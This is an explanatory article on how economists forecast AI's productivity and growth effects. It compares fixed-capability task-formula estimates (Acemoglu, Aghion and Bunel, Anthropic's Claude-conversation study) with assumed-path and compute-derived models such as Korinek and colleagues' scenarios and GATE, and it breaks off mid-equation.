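# Whether macroeconomic models of AI should build in capability growth from compute scaling

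## How AI capability enters an economic forecast

Economists who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how much faster an economy will grow because people and firms use it. Their published estimates range from under a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to about thirty points. They disagree about how quickly businesses will adopt AI and how much the work it cannot do will hold back the rest. They also disagree about capability, meaning the tasks an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Most forecasters hold capability near its present level or let it improve along a path they choose. A smaller group calculates future capability from growth in computing power, in the methods for using it and in spending on both. Whether macroeconomic models should include that calculation is partly a dispute between economics and AI research, which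 use different vocabularies.

### Growth and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. It grows when more people work, when they have more capital (machines, buildings, software), or when the same labour and capital produce more. The last of these is a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

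Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, assume that without AI, US GDP would grow by 2 percent a year. They attribute 1 point of that to TFP, 0.2 to a growing workforce and 0.8 to a growing capital stock. Capital grows partly because rising productivity gives firms reason to invest. An extra point of TFP growth therefore adds more than a point to GDP growth once investment has caught up, so a TFP forecast will look smaller than a GDP forecast of the same event.

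The usual baselines from government agencies and private forecasters are close to that 2 percent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. An extra point a year makes a large difference by comparison, since an economy is 22 percent larger after ten years at 2 percent growth and 34 percent larger at 3 percent. For a country with a GDP of $30 trillion, about that of the United States, the gap in the tenth year would be about $3.7 trillion. An extra 0.07 points a year would leave the same economy 0.7 percent larger after a decade than without it. At 30 percent growth a year, an economy would be nearly fourteen times its original size after a decade.

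### The task formula

Most of these forecasts start from a task-based model, in which production consists of many tasks and either people or machines do each one. To get from tasks to the whole economy, economists use a result from 1978, Hulten's theorem. In an efficient economy, a small fall in the cost of one activity raises total TFP by the size of that fall multiplied by the activity's share of total spending. Adding up over all the tasks that AI makes cheaper gives the formula that Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, made standard:

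TFP gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The share counts tasks by their weight in the economy, so an hour of surgery counts for more than an hour of filing.

Suppose AI affects 10 percent of tasks over the next decade and cuts their cost by 20 percent. TFP then rises by 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 percent, which is about 0.2 points a year. Both factors depend on AI capability. The 10 percent might include drafting an insurer's letters but not settling its claims, because present systems make too many mistakes on claims. A better system would add claims to the share of tasks affected. It would also increase the saving on letters, since staff would spend less time correcting drafts. If the share rose to 30 percent and the saving to 40 percent, TFP would rise by 12 percent over the decade, six times the first estimate. A forecaster who uses today's figures for both factors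 is assuming that capability stays at today's level, even if the model has no variable for it.

The affected share also depends on adoption, because a task counts as affected only when AI can do it and somebody uses AI for it. Korinek and colleagues treat capability and adoption separately. In their middle scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of the work people do, firms use it on 40 percent of that work, and labour earns 60 percent of national income. Multiplying the three gives an affected share of about 7 percent of the economy. The cost of each affected piece of work falls by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 36 percent. Multiplying the share by 0.45 (0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45) gives a TFP gain of about 3.2 percent by 2030, compared with 2.9 percent from the exact solution of their model. The two figures differ because the product relies on Hulten's theorem, an approximation that holds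 for small changes and becomes less accurate as the assumed effect of AI grows.

Forecasts that use the same formula can differ greatly depending on the inputs. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, the MIT Stone Center's online comparison of published estimates, includes two such forecasts. Acemoglu estimates that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who chose a larger value for every factor, estimate 0.68.

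### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step. Training, which sets the model's parameters, is a fixed cost because the developer can copy the finished model freely. Running the model, called inference, takes additional compute for each task.

Hardware price-performance is how much calculation a dollar of chips buys. *GATE* (2025), which introduced a growth model of the same name from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the price of an Nvidia H100 chip as about $30,000 and its speed as around 10^15 operations a second, so a dollar buys roughly 10^18 operations a year, before the cost of cooling, power and networking. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that, as of November 2026, performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since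 2023. The compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown much faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Most of the growth in compute therefore comes from larger budgets, and the rest from cheaper calculation.

Developers also learn to train models to the same ability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The estimate that most researchers quote is a little faster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives it as 2.83-fold a year, which halves the necessary compute every eight months.

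Compute-centric models combine the two trends into a single number, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. Suppose that each year a developer's physical compute grows fivefold and its algorithms become 2.83 times as efficient. After two years, the developer has 25 times the physical compute and each operation does the work of about 8 at the start, so effective compute has grown about 200-fold.

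Compute growth and algorithmic progress, which are multiplied to give effective compute, may not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility that growth in compute explains most of the measured algorithmic progress, because some improvements in method pay off only at large scale. If so, a slowdown in chip purchases would also slow algorithmic progress, and a forecaster who projected each trend separately would overestimate effective compute.

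### What a scaling law measures

The link from compute to capability starts with scaling laws, measured regularities that relate a model's error to its compute, size and training data. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text, and its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in all three quantities, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Later researchers added a floor, and *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) gives the general form, here with compute as the input:

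L(C) = ε + (C₀ / C)^α

L is the loss, C is compute and C₀ is a constant that researchers fit to the data. The floor ε is the error that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent α sets how fast the rest of the error shrinks.

That exponent is small. With an illustrative value of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the removable error by 11 percent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and halving the removable error would take about a million times the compute. The exponent also varies between experiments, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model that may not hold outside the range where it has been tested. Recent data support this view. Cotra and Denain found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early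 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, so extending the earlier trend would have missed the acceleration.

The left-hand side of the equation is prediction error, or loss, which is not what an employer pays for, but it is still informative. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, regards it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as the key to the whole arc of AI progress. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, likewise says that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns from text. But as Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers teach the model to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same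 pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Even a perfect scaling law would not provide all the inputs to the task formula. For example, it would not predict what share of insurance claims a model can settle, or how much that would save. Deriving economic growth from compute requires a second relation, from effective compute to tasks, for which there is much less evidence.

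### Fixed, assumed or derived

A fixed-capability forecast is based on existing AI. The forecaster looks up which tasks current systems can do or substantially speed up (economists call this exposure), finds experiments that measure how much time or money they save, and puts the results into the formula. Growth then comes from diffusion, the spread of the technology through firms and households. Acemoglu's estimate is the best-known example.

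In an assumed-path forecast, AI improves at a speed that the forecaster sets. Korinek and colleagues assume an S-shaped curve for the share of tasks that AI can affect, another for AI's diffusion, and a straight line for the gain on each task. They do this for modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, without assigning probabilities. In these scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 and 32 percent higher, respectively, than it would have been without AI. Capability is exogenous, meaning that it is set outside the model, so investment within a scenario cannot make AI improve faster.

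Compute-centric models make capability endogenous, meaning that other variables in the model determine it. In GATE, spending on chips and research raises effective compute, which raises the share of tasks that AI can do, and part of the additional output pays for more chips and research. Slower investment therefore slows capability growth.

Some forecasts combine these approaches. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses measured exposure but assumes that the saving per task rises from about 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) rank tasks by the computation they require, which resembles a compute-centric approach, but they choose the date of full automation themselves, 20 years ahead in one scenario and 5 in another. Compute-centric models also depend on a choice by the modeler, because nobody has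 observed how much effective compute would automate everything.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts from 2023 to 2025. They differ in region, period and what they measure, so their headline numbers are only loosely comparable. Briggs and Kodnani (2023) of Goldman Sachs, for example, forecast US labour productivity over the ten years after businesses have widely adopted AI, a period with no fixed start date. The MIT Stone Center calculates that TFP gains average 2.1 points a year to 2030 in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which GDP growth reaches 15 percent in 2030.

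The largest figures, Korinek and Suh's 18 percent and GATE's 30 percent, are total growth rates, so the extra growth is two or three points less. GATE's makers built it for qualitative insight and are cautious about its output. For example, the default run has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call extremely unlikely. Six of the published forecasts compare as follows.

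| Forecast | Extra annual growth, in percentage points | Measure, region and period | Treatment of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024, published 2025) | 0.07 | TFP, United States, ten years | Fixed |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | 0.15 | Productivity and GDP, United States, to 2035 | Mostly fixed, with savings that rise |
| Briggs and Kodnani (2023) | 1.5 | Labour productivity, United States, ten years after wide adoption | Assumed level |
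| Korinek and colleagues (2026) | 0.12, 0.51 or 2.10, by scenario | TFP, United States, six years to 2030 | Assumed path |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | About 16 (18 in total) | Output, stylised economy, full automation within 20 years | Assumed path |
| *GATE* (2025) | About 27 (30 in total) | World output, by 2035 | Derived from compute |

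## The case for forecasting from what AI can already do

Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 percentage points a year is the smallest in the comparison above, although he finds recent language models impressive and accepts the experiments in which they save workers time. He argues for the task formula because it requires a forecaster to estimate which tasks AI will change and how much money it will save on them, instead of simply assuming a large growth rate. Other economists can check both estimates. After filling in the formula from existing studies, he concludes that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains".

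The same reasoning explains why he leaves out systems more capable than those now in view. Nobody can run an experiment on a system that does not exist, so any saving a forecaster assigns to one is a guess, and in a formula with so few inputs a single guess can outweigh all the measurements. A decade is also a short time for adoption. Fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because factory owners first had to rearrange their machines (Aghion and Bunel 2024, *AI and Growth*). If a much better AI system appears in the eighth year of a forecast, few firms will have reorganised their work around it by the tenth, so most of the decade's gains will come from systems that firms could buy near the start of the decade.

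### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu splits each factor of the task formula in two, which gives four inputs.

The first is exposure, which Acemoglu puts at 20 percent. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate about 19,000 tasks from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, by how much of the work AI could do. Their measure covers what language models could do at the time and what they could do once developers had built further software around them. Acemoglu dropped every task rated 50 percent or less, combined the rest into occupations and weighted each occupation by its share of US wages. His forecast therefore allows for some improvement on the AI of 2023, but only of a kind that people could already foresee.

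Automating many exposed tasks would cost more than it would save. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) studied this for computer vision, software that interprets images, and found that AI would pay for itself in 23 percent of exposed tasks. Acemoglu applies their figure to all exposed tasks, including clerical work and writing. He admits that this is "not an innocuous step" and that he had no equivalent figure for other kinds of AI.

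For the saving on each task, he averages two experiments. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that professionals finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster with ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) found that customer-service staff resolved queries 14 percent faster with an AI assistant. The average is 27 percent. Because that is a saving on labour alone, he multiplies it by labour's share of costs in the industries concerned, 53.5 percent. The full calculation is:

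Share of tasks affected: 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

Average cost saving: 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144

TFP gain over ten years: 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

These figures are from the published version. The first draft, from April 2024, gave 0.71 percent because it used a labour share of 57 percent. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1.16 percent over the decade if capital grows in proportion to TFP, and by at most 1.56 percent if firms respond as they did to earlier automation.

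He also tries other inputs. In a third experiment, Peng and colleagues (2023) found that programmers finished a set task 56 percent faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Including this experiment raises the TFP gain to 0.89 percent. If the cost of computer vision fell by 10 percent a year, about 30 percent of exposed tasks would be worth automating instead of 23 percent, and the gain would be about 0.9 percent. He thinks the gain would change substantially only if AI affected a larger share of tasks.

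### Tasks that are hard to learn

Acemoglu thinks 0.66 percent is too high, because the experiments covered tasks that suit AI. He calls a task easy to learn if people can observe whether the result is right and a simple rule leads to it, as with transcribing a recording or keeping equipment records. He considers tasks such as diagnosing, advising and hiring hard to learn, because the right action depends on context and success has no clear measure. An AI system has to learn these tasks by copying what people do, so he expects it to save much less on them.

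Acemoglu's research assistant classified 500 exposed tasks as easy or hard by hand, and a statistical model trained on those examples sorted all 4,089. Weighted by wages, about 73 percent were easy. No experiment had measured savings on the hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumed a labour saving of 7 percent, half of what customer-service staff achieved. That lowers the total cost of a hard task by 3.7 percent. Easy tasks make up 3.3 percent of the economy and hard ones 1.3 percent, so the formula becomes 0.033 × 0.144 + 0.013 × 0.037, which gives 0.53 percent when the shares are not rounded.

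This lower figure has weaker support than the 0.66. The 7 percent is his own guess, and his reasoning for it assumes that AI will keep learning hard tasks mainly by imitation. That is a prediction about capability, which this forecasting approach is meant to avoid.

### What the estimate leaves open

Acemoglu limits his claims to the medium term, about ten years. He mentions that AI could transform science but leaves this out because large advances of that sort "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". He also leaves out a rapid transformation of the whole economy, even one approaching a "singularity", which he calls "a possibility that cannot be completely ruled out" but for which he sees no evidence so far. He gives no probability for either. His upper bound of 0.66 percent applies only to what AI of roughly the present kind will do by making existing tasks cheaper.

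He has kept to this position as the technology has improved. The Logic, a business news site, reported that in 2026 he called AI progress "spell-binding" but argued that any huge productivity boom would take longer than the industry expects. He has also said that the 0.5 percent increase he forecasts is worth having, and is disappointing only compared with what the technology industry has promised.

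### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel reach their 0.68 points a year with different inputs, which the MIT Stone Center sets beside Acemoglu's:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
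| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

No single input accounts for the tenfold gap. Three moderately higher figures multiply into a much higher one.

The exposure figure of 60 percent comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who rated the abilities a job requires instead of its separate tasks. Aghion and Bunel assume that the exposed share of tasks is close to the exposed share of GDP, which the study did not measure. Their saving of 40 percent is the average of all three experiments, using a later result from the customer-service firm, where the gain had grown from 14 percent in the first month to about 25 percent. Combining the two figures could overstate AI's effect, because a broad definition of exposure includes tasks that AI helps with only a little, while the experiments covered tasks it helps with a lot.

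Aghion and Bunel's 50 percent comes from the same study as Acemoglu's 23 percent. Svanberg and colleagues estimated how the profitable share would grow over ten years as costs fell, and it reaches about 50 percent if costs fall by 22 percent a year, the recent trend for computing. Aghion and Bunel object that using 23 percent for the whole decade amounts to assuming that AI will get no cheaper. Acemoglu had already argued that programming and data also cost money, so cheaper chips do not make automation cheaper at the same rate. Computing costs have since fallen faster, which favours Aghion and Bunel. At the rate Epoch AI reports, the cost of a given calculation has fallen by about a third a year since 2023.

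Profitability is therefore the only input for which Aghion and Bunel allow for ten years of progress, and it explains a factor of 2.2. The remaining factor of almost five comes from different readings of evidence about AI that existed by mid-2024. Their estimates range from 0.07 points a year, with every input at its lowest plausible value, to 1.24 with every input at its highest. They also estimated a gain of 0.8 points a year if AI resembles the computer boom of the 1990s and 1.3 if it resembles electricity.

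### An estimate from people's use of AI

Forecasts that hold AI capability fixed are not always small. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) analyzed 100,000 conversations between users and Claude, the company's AI model. Claude itself estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. By its estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent.

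To check such estimates, the researchers tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks whose actual working time they knew. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the true times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for estimates by the developers, who knew far more about each job. The researchers then weighted the time savings by wages, counted no savings from tasks that did not appear in the conversations, and assumed that the whole US economy would adopt AI within ten years. On these assumptions, AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and about 1.1 points to TFP growth.

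That is about sixteen times Acemoglu's figure, and most of the difference comes from the saving per task. Anthropic's method counts finishing a task in a fifth of the time as a gain of 1.6, the natural logarithm of five, compared with Acemoglu's 0.27. Most of the rest comes from Anthropic's assumption that everyone adopts AI.

Anthropic held capability constant to measure what existing models would achieve if the pattern of use in its sample spread through the economy. The researchers write that the assumption "seems unlikely to hold" and that the result is not a prediction, though it could prove to be a rough lower bound as models improve. They plan to repeat the measurement with later models, so that changes in the estimate show how much the models' progress is worth. Holding capability constant is useful for this kind of measurement even to people who expect rapid improvement.

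The 1.8-point estimate has its own problems. It leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after a conversation ends, and people probably bring Claude the tasks it does best. Randomised trials have found time savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and in some cases a loss of time. According to the technology news site The Decoder, a January 2026 Anthropic report lowered the gain to between 1.0 and 1.2 points by accounting for tasks at which Claude fails. Accounting for essential tasks that AI cannot speed up lowers it further. The estimate for existing AI fell by at least a third within two months, although the AI had not changed much. This supports the view that forecasters should establish present effects before they add future ones.

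### The list from 2016

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), written when Erdil was a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that forecasting from AI's current abilities has failed before. It reproduces a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show managers what AI could and could not do. The table includes none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as answering questions, understanding texts, generating images, programming and mathematics. Larger models and better algorithms produced all of these within nine years.

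Economists had made similar mistakes. In 2013 Frey and Osborne reasoned that computers could take over only tasks whose rules a programmer could write down. Later in the decade, when most AI systems classified data or made predictions, a popular book described AI as a way to make prediction cheaper. Each account fitted the AI of its day but not the kind that came next. Erdil considers Acemoglu's 0.7 percent a reasonable estimate for what he calls "LLMs, but better". But he expects AI of the 2030s to do many things that current systems cannot do at all, and he thinks most of the economic gains will come from those.

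Erdil's alternative starts with the human brain, which shows that roughly 10^15 operations a second, after about 10^24 operations of training, are enough for any mental task a person can do, given a good enough algorithm. AI developers already have that much compute but lack the algorithm. Erdil estimates that finding it would take at most 10^45 operations, based on how much computation evolution could have used. He then treats each tenfold increase in compute up to that limit as equally likely to succeed. Compute spent on AI should grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which gives a chance of around 20 percent of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, but adds that the true chance is probably well above 10 percent, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

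Erdil's history is a good reason to distrust any list of tasks that AI will never do. His alternative is much less secure, because its result depends on his choice of upper limit and his even spread of probability, and no measurement supports either. Acemoglu's method is designed to exclude such inputs. Erdil also accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does passably, and firms will automate those tasks first.

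The 2016 table can also support the other side. US productivity grew by about 1.4 percent a year over roughly the following decade, according to Fortune (2026), which is not a boom. Forecasts based on the table would have been badly wrong about AI's abilities but about right in predicting a small effect on growth. This is a weak test, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, after most of the decade had passed.

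The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the customer-service study, estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025. He points to official revisions that cut the year's job gains from 584,000 to 181,000 while output kept growing, and concludes that the gains from AI have started to appear. If AI caused all the growth above 1.4 percent, it added more in one year than the 1.16 percent of GDP that Acemoglu expects over a decade. Nobody has shown that it did, and productivity can swing this much in one year for other reasons. But a few more years at 2.7 percent would be hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's estimate.

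### Effects outside the formula

Acemoglu lists four ways AI can raise productivity and estimates the effects of two, automating tasks and helping people with tasks they still do. He leaves out a third, improving work that machines already do, because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. That is true of chatbots, but engineers use the same kind of neural network in robots, driverless cars and fraud detection, where better AI would improve existing machines. His reason therefore doesn't justify leaving these gains out of a conclusion about AI in general.

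The fourth is the creation of new tasks and products. He agrees that this could matter more than cheaper versions of old tasks, as it did with electricity and the internet. He omits it partly because it is hard to measure and partly because he thinks the industry is more interested in replacing workers and selling advertising. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he says of the new tasks, "I don't think we know those yet." Some new tasks could also do harm. Using a study of what students would pay to be rid of social media, he calculates that manipulative uses of AI might add 2 percent to GDP while reducing welfare by the equivalent of 0.72 percent. This is a reason not to treat every addition to GDP as a benefit, but the calculation doesn't estimate the effect of useful new tasks.

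AI in science is the most serious omission for a long forecast. Cheaper production adds to growth only until every firm has adopted the technology, but a faster supply of ideas can raise the growth rate permanently, as Aghion and Bunel explain. They leave this effect out of their own estimate because they cannot quantify it, and they note that researchers still have to make and test the millions of new materials that an AI system proposes. Anthropic's estimate leaves it out as well. Acemoglu's reply has some force over ten years, because testing and manufacturing will hold back many discoveries, but it weakens with every additional decade. In a forecast for 2050, the omission could matter more than everything the formula includes.

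### How the inputs have aged

Acemoglu's exposure figure now looks low. The Penn Wharton Budget Model put exposure at about 40 percent of GDP in 2025, twice his share, according to Cunningham's collection of forecasts. Part of the difference comes from how they define exposure. Acemoglu excluded every task that AI could do only half of, while Penn Wharton included all the work in jobs where AI could do at least half of the tasks. Doubling Acemoglu's exposure figure and changing nothing else raises his estimated TFP gain to 1.3 percent over the decade, close to Penn Wharton's 1.5 percent.

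The profitability figure is out of date but has not been replaced. Penn Wharton kept 23 percent, and so did economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) who in 2025 forecast a gain of about 1 percent for Europe. Several forecasts that are mainly about language models therefore rely on a result about computer vision at the prices of the early 2020s. The costs probably differ, because a firm often has to pay for a vision system suited to its own premises but can rent a language model by the month. The IMF economists limited their forecast to five years because the formula does not capture AI's long-term transformational effects.

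Newer estimates built up by industry are higher too. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) calculate gains for 65 US industries and find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The same economists' main scenarios in 2024 gave 0.25 to 0.6 points. Their highest figure is more than thirteen times Acemoglu's for the US over the same ten years.

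Economists writing for Anthropic's institute no longer hold capability fixed. The modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues uses inputs very close to Acemoglu's. It assumes that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks and that firms use it on a fifth of that work. The resulting TFP gain is 0.7 percent by 2030, slightly more than Acemoglu allows for a full decade.

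## The case for assuming a path of improvement

Korinek and colleagues assume a level of AI capability for 2030 without explaining how AI reaches it. Economists who work this way accept Erdil's point that a list of present abilities goes out of date, but they think they can make a forecast without settling what drives AI progress. A growth model needs an assumption about what AI can do in a given year, and those abilities have the same effect on output whether they came from more chips, better algorithms or better training data.

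They can also point out that AI researchers themselves have not settled the question. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, reviewed the evidence and interviewed experts for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. They could not rule out any of four outcomes: AI might stall at tasks that take people hours, improve slowly, keep advancing to month-long professional tasks, or accelerate until it matches or surpasses people at all cognitive work. The experts had little confidence in their own forecasts, and Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the outcomes. Their evidence ends in October 2025, before most of the faster fall in pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain measured. That faster fall counts against a stall but does not show how far progress will go.

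Assuming a path also separates technical uncertainty from economic uncertainty. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios under three rates of AI progress (slowed, continued and taken off), and scenarios that share a rate differ in other uncertainties, such as adoption. A Chicago Fed survey similarly asks forecasters about growth under given scenarios of AI progress. Two people who agree about the technology but disagree about the economy can then see where their disagreement lies. Korinek and colleagues hope economists will come to express their disagreements about AI as disagreements over a few measurable numbers.

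### Better AI as a larger saving

The Penn Wharton forecast is the most cautious of this kind. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) multiplies the result of Acemoglu's formula by an adoption rate. He projects adoption from the spread of personal computers, the internet, cloud computing and smartphones. If generative AI follows the same pattern, firms will have almost fully adopted it within about fifteen years.

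Arnon models better AI mainly as a larger labour saving on each task. He sets the saving at 25 percent today, the average of several studies, and lets it rise to 40 percent "over the coming decades". He also lets the profitable share of exposed tasks grow from 23 percent. Because exposed industries are also growing faster than others, the affected share of GDP rises from just under 10 percent to about 15 percent in two decades. The ratings of which tasks AI can do stay the same throughout, so in this forecast AI never becomes able to do a task that the original raters thought was beyond it.

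The extra growth is 0.01 points in 2025, peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032, and then shrinks as fewer firms are left to adopt. GDP is 1.5 percent higher by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The later figures depend a good deal on the assumed changes. If labour makes up about 55 percent of the cost of exposed tasks, close to Acemoglu's estimate, full adoption would raise TFP by about 1.3 percent at today's saving and affected share, and by about 3.3 percent at the later saving and share.

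Arnon does not derive the 40 percent figure. It happens to equal the time saving that Noy and Zhang measured for short writing tasks in 2023, so he is in effect assuming that the average task will eventually gain what one well-suited task gained from an early version of ChatGPT. That is a small improvement over decades. He warns that developments in AI could change his estimates significantly, and he leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation.

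### Better AI as a longer list of tasks

OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, calculate each industry's gain by multiplying the productivity gain on a task, the share of the industry's tasks that AI can speed up (its exposure) and the share of firms that adopt AI. They then combine the industries in a model in which each buys from the others. In a later presentation of the work, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025) assume a 30 percent gain per task in all their main scenarios but vary adoption and exposure. In the low scenario, 23 percent of firms adopt AI, and exposure covers what the language models of 2023 could do. In the high scenario, 40 percent adopt it, and exposure also covers what those models could do with additional software built on top.

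Exposure is the parameter that represents better AI, and "expanded capabilities" means better software around a 2023 model. Acemoglu's exposure figure already allows for some such improvement. The high scenario also raises adoption, which makes the effect of capability hard to isolate. Extra TFP growth rises from 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, a factor of 2.4. The rise in adoption from 23% to 40% would alone account for a factor of about 1.7, which leaves about 1.4 for the increase in exposure. A third scenario produces a smaller gain than the high one, with the same average adoption but spread unevenly, and with limits on how customers, workers and capital can respond.

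Two additional scenarios go further. In one, AI doubles productivity in the three most exposed industries and raises it by 14 percent elsewhere. In the other, robots extend the usual 30 percent gain to physical tasks. The robot scenario produces larger gains than the main scenarios, even though the saving on each task is no higher. Large gains in a few industries add less overall because those industries' prices fall, customers buy little more of their output, and a growing share of spending goes to industries that AI has barely changed.

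The same approach gives different estimates for different countries. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, estimate that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, but 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, where finance and professional services are smaller. The top of each range assumes expanded capabilities and adoption as fast as that of mobile phones, which gives 0.8 to 1.3 points across countries. The middle scenario differs only in assuming slower adoption, modelled on computers and the internet, which gives 0.5 to 1 point.

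### The Anthropic Institute's model

Korinek and colleagues built their model to represent much larger changes. It divides each task, such as reviewing contracts, into many instances, such as one contract review. AI spreads instance by instance, so some reviews use it while others do not. Total output Y combines the output y of every instance i:

Y = [ Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) · yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight ωᵢ is the instance's share of spending before AI. The elasticity σ, which Korinek and colleagues set at 0.5, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. At that value, if the price of one kind of work falls by 10 percent relative to the rest, customers buy only about 5 percent more of it, so spending moves towards the work that AI has not made cheaper.

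The model has two groups of workers. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62.4 percent of them, and AI can affect only the tasks in these occupations. The model includes no advances in robotics, which is the main reason its scenarios stop in 2030. Either a worker or capital performs each instance of a task, whichever is cheaper. AI can help the worker, which Korinek and colleagues call augmentation, or take over the instance, in which case capital does the work.

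A user of the model sets five paths:

| Input | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost per AI-assisted instance, logarithmic scale | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI's work that is automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

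Two more inputs are how easily displaced workers change occupation and how quickly growing occupations advertise jobs. The first and third rows of the table represent better AI. A cost fall of 0.80 means the work costs 55 percent less.

The paths start from measurements in mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues estimate from records of Claude use that AI could affect 14 percent of tasks, and from a Census Bureau survey of firms that people used it on about 10 percent of the work in those tasks. The 2030 values are assumptions. The range for the share of tasks comes from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which Acemoglu also used, so even the extreme scenario stays within what raters thought language models and further software could do. That scenario is extreme mostly because AI saves much more on each task and firms use it far more widely.

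### How the inputs interact

The gain in TFP is approximately the product of the share of tasks, adoption, the cost saving and labour's share of income. It is twenty times larger in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, because the share of tasks is 2.5 times larger, adoption is 3 times larger and the cost saving is about 2.7 times larger. With extreme AI and modest adoption, TFP would rise by about 4.8 percent. With modest AI and extreme adoption, it would rise by about 2.2 percent. With both at their extreme values, it would rise by about 14.4 percent.

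The user sets capability and adoption separately, so better AI leads more firms to adopt it only if the user builds that in. This keeps the two uncertainties apart, as intended, but it leaves out a link that probably exists.

Capital is the remaining part of the calculation. When AI automates an instance, firms need computers and data centres to do what a worker did, so the demand for capital rises. Its supply follows a simple rule:

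Δ ln K = ε × Δ ln r

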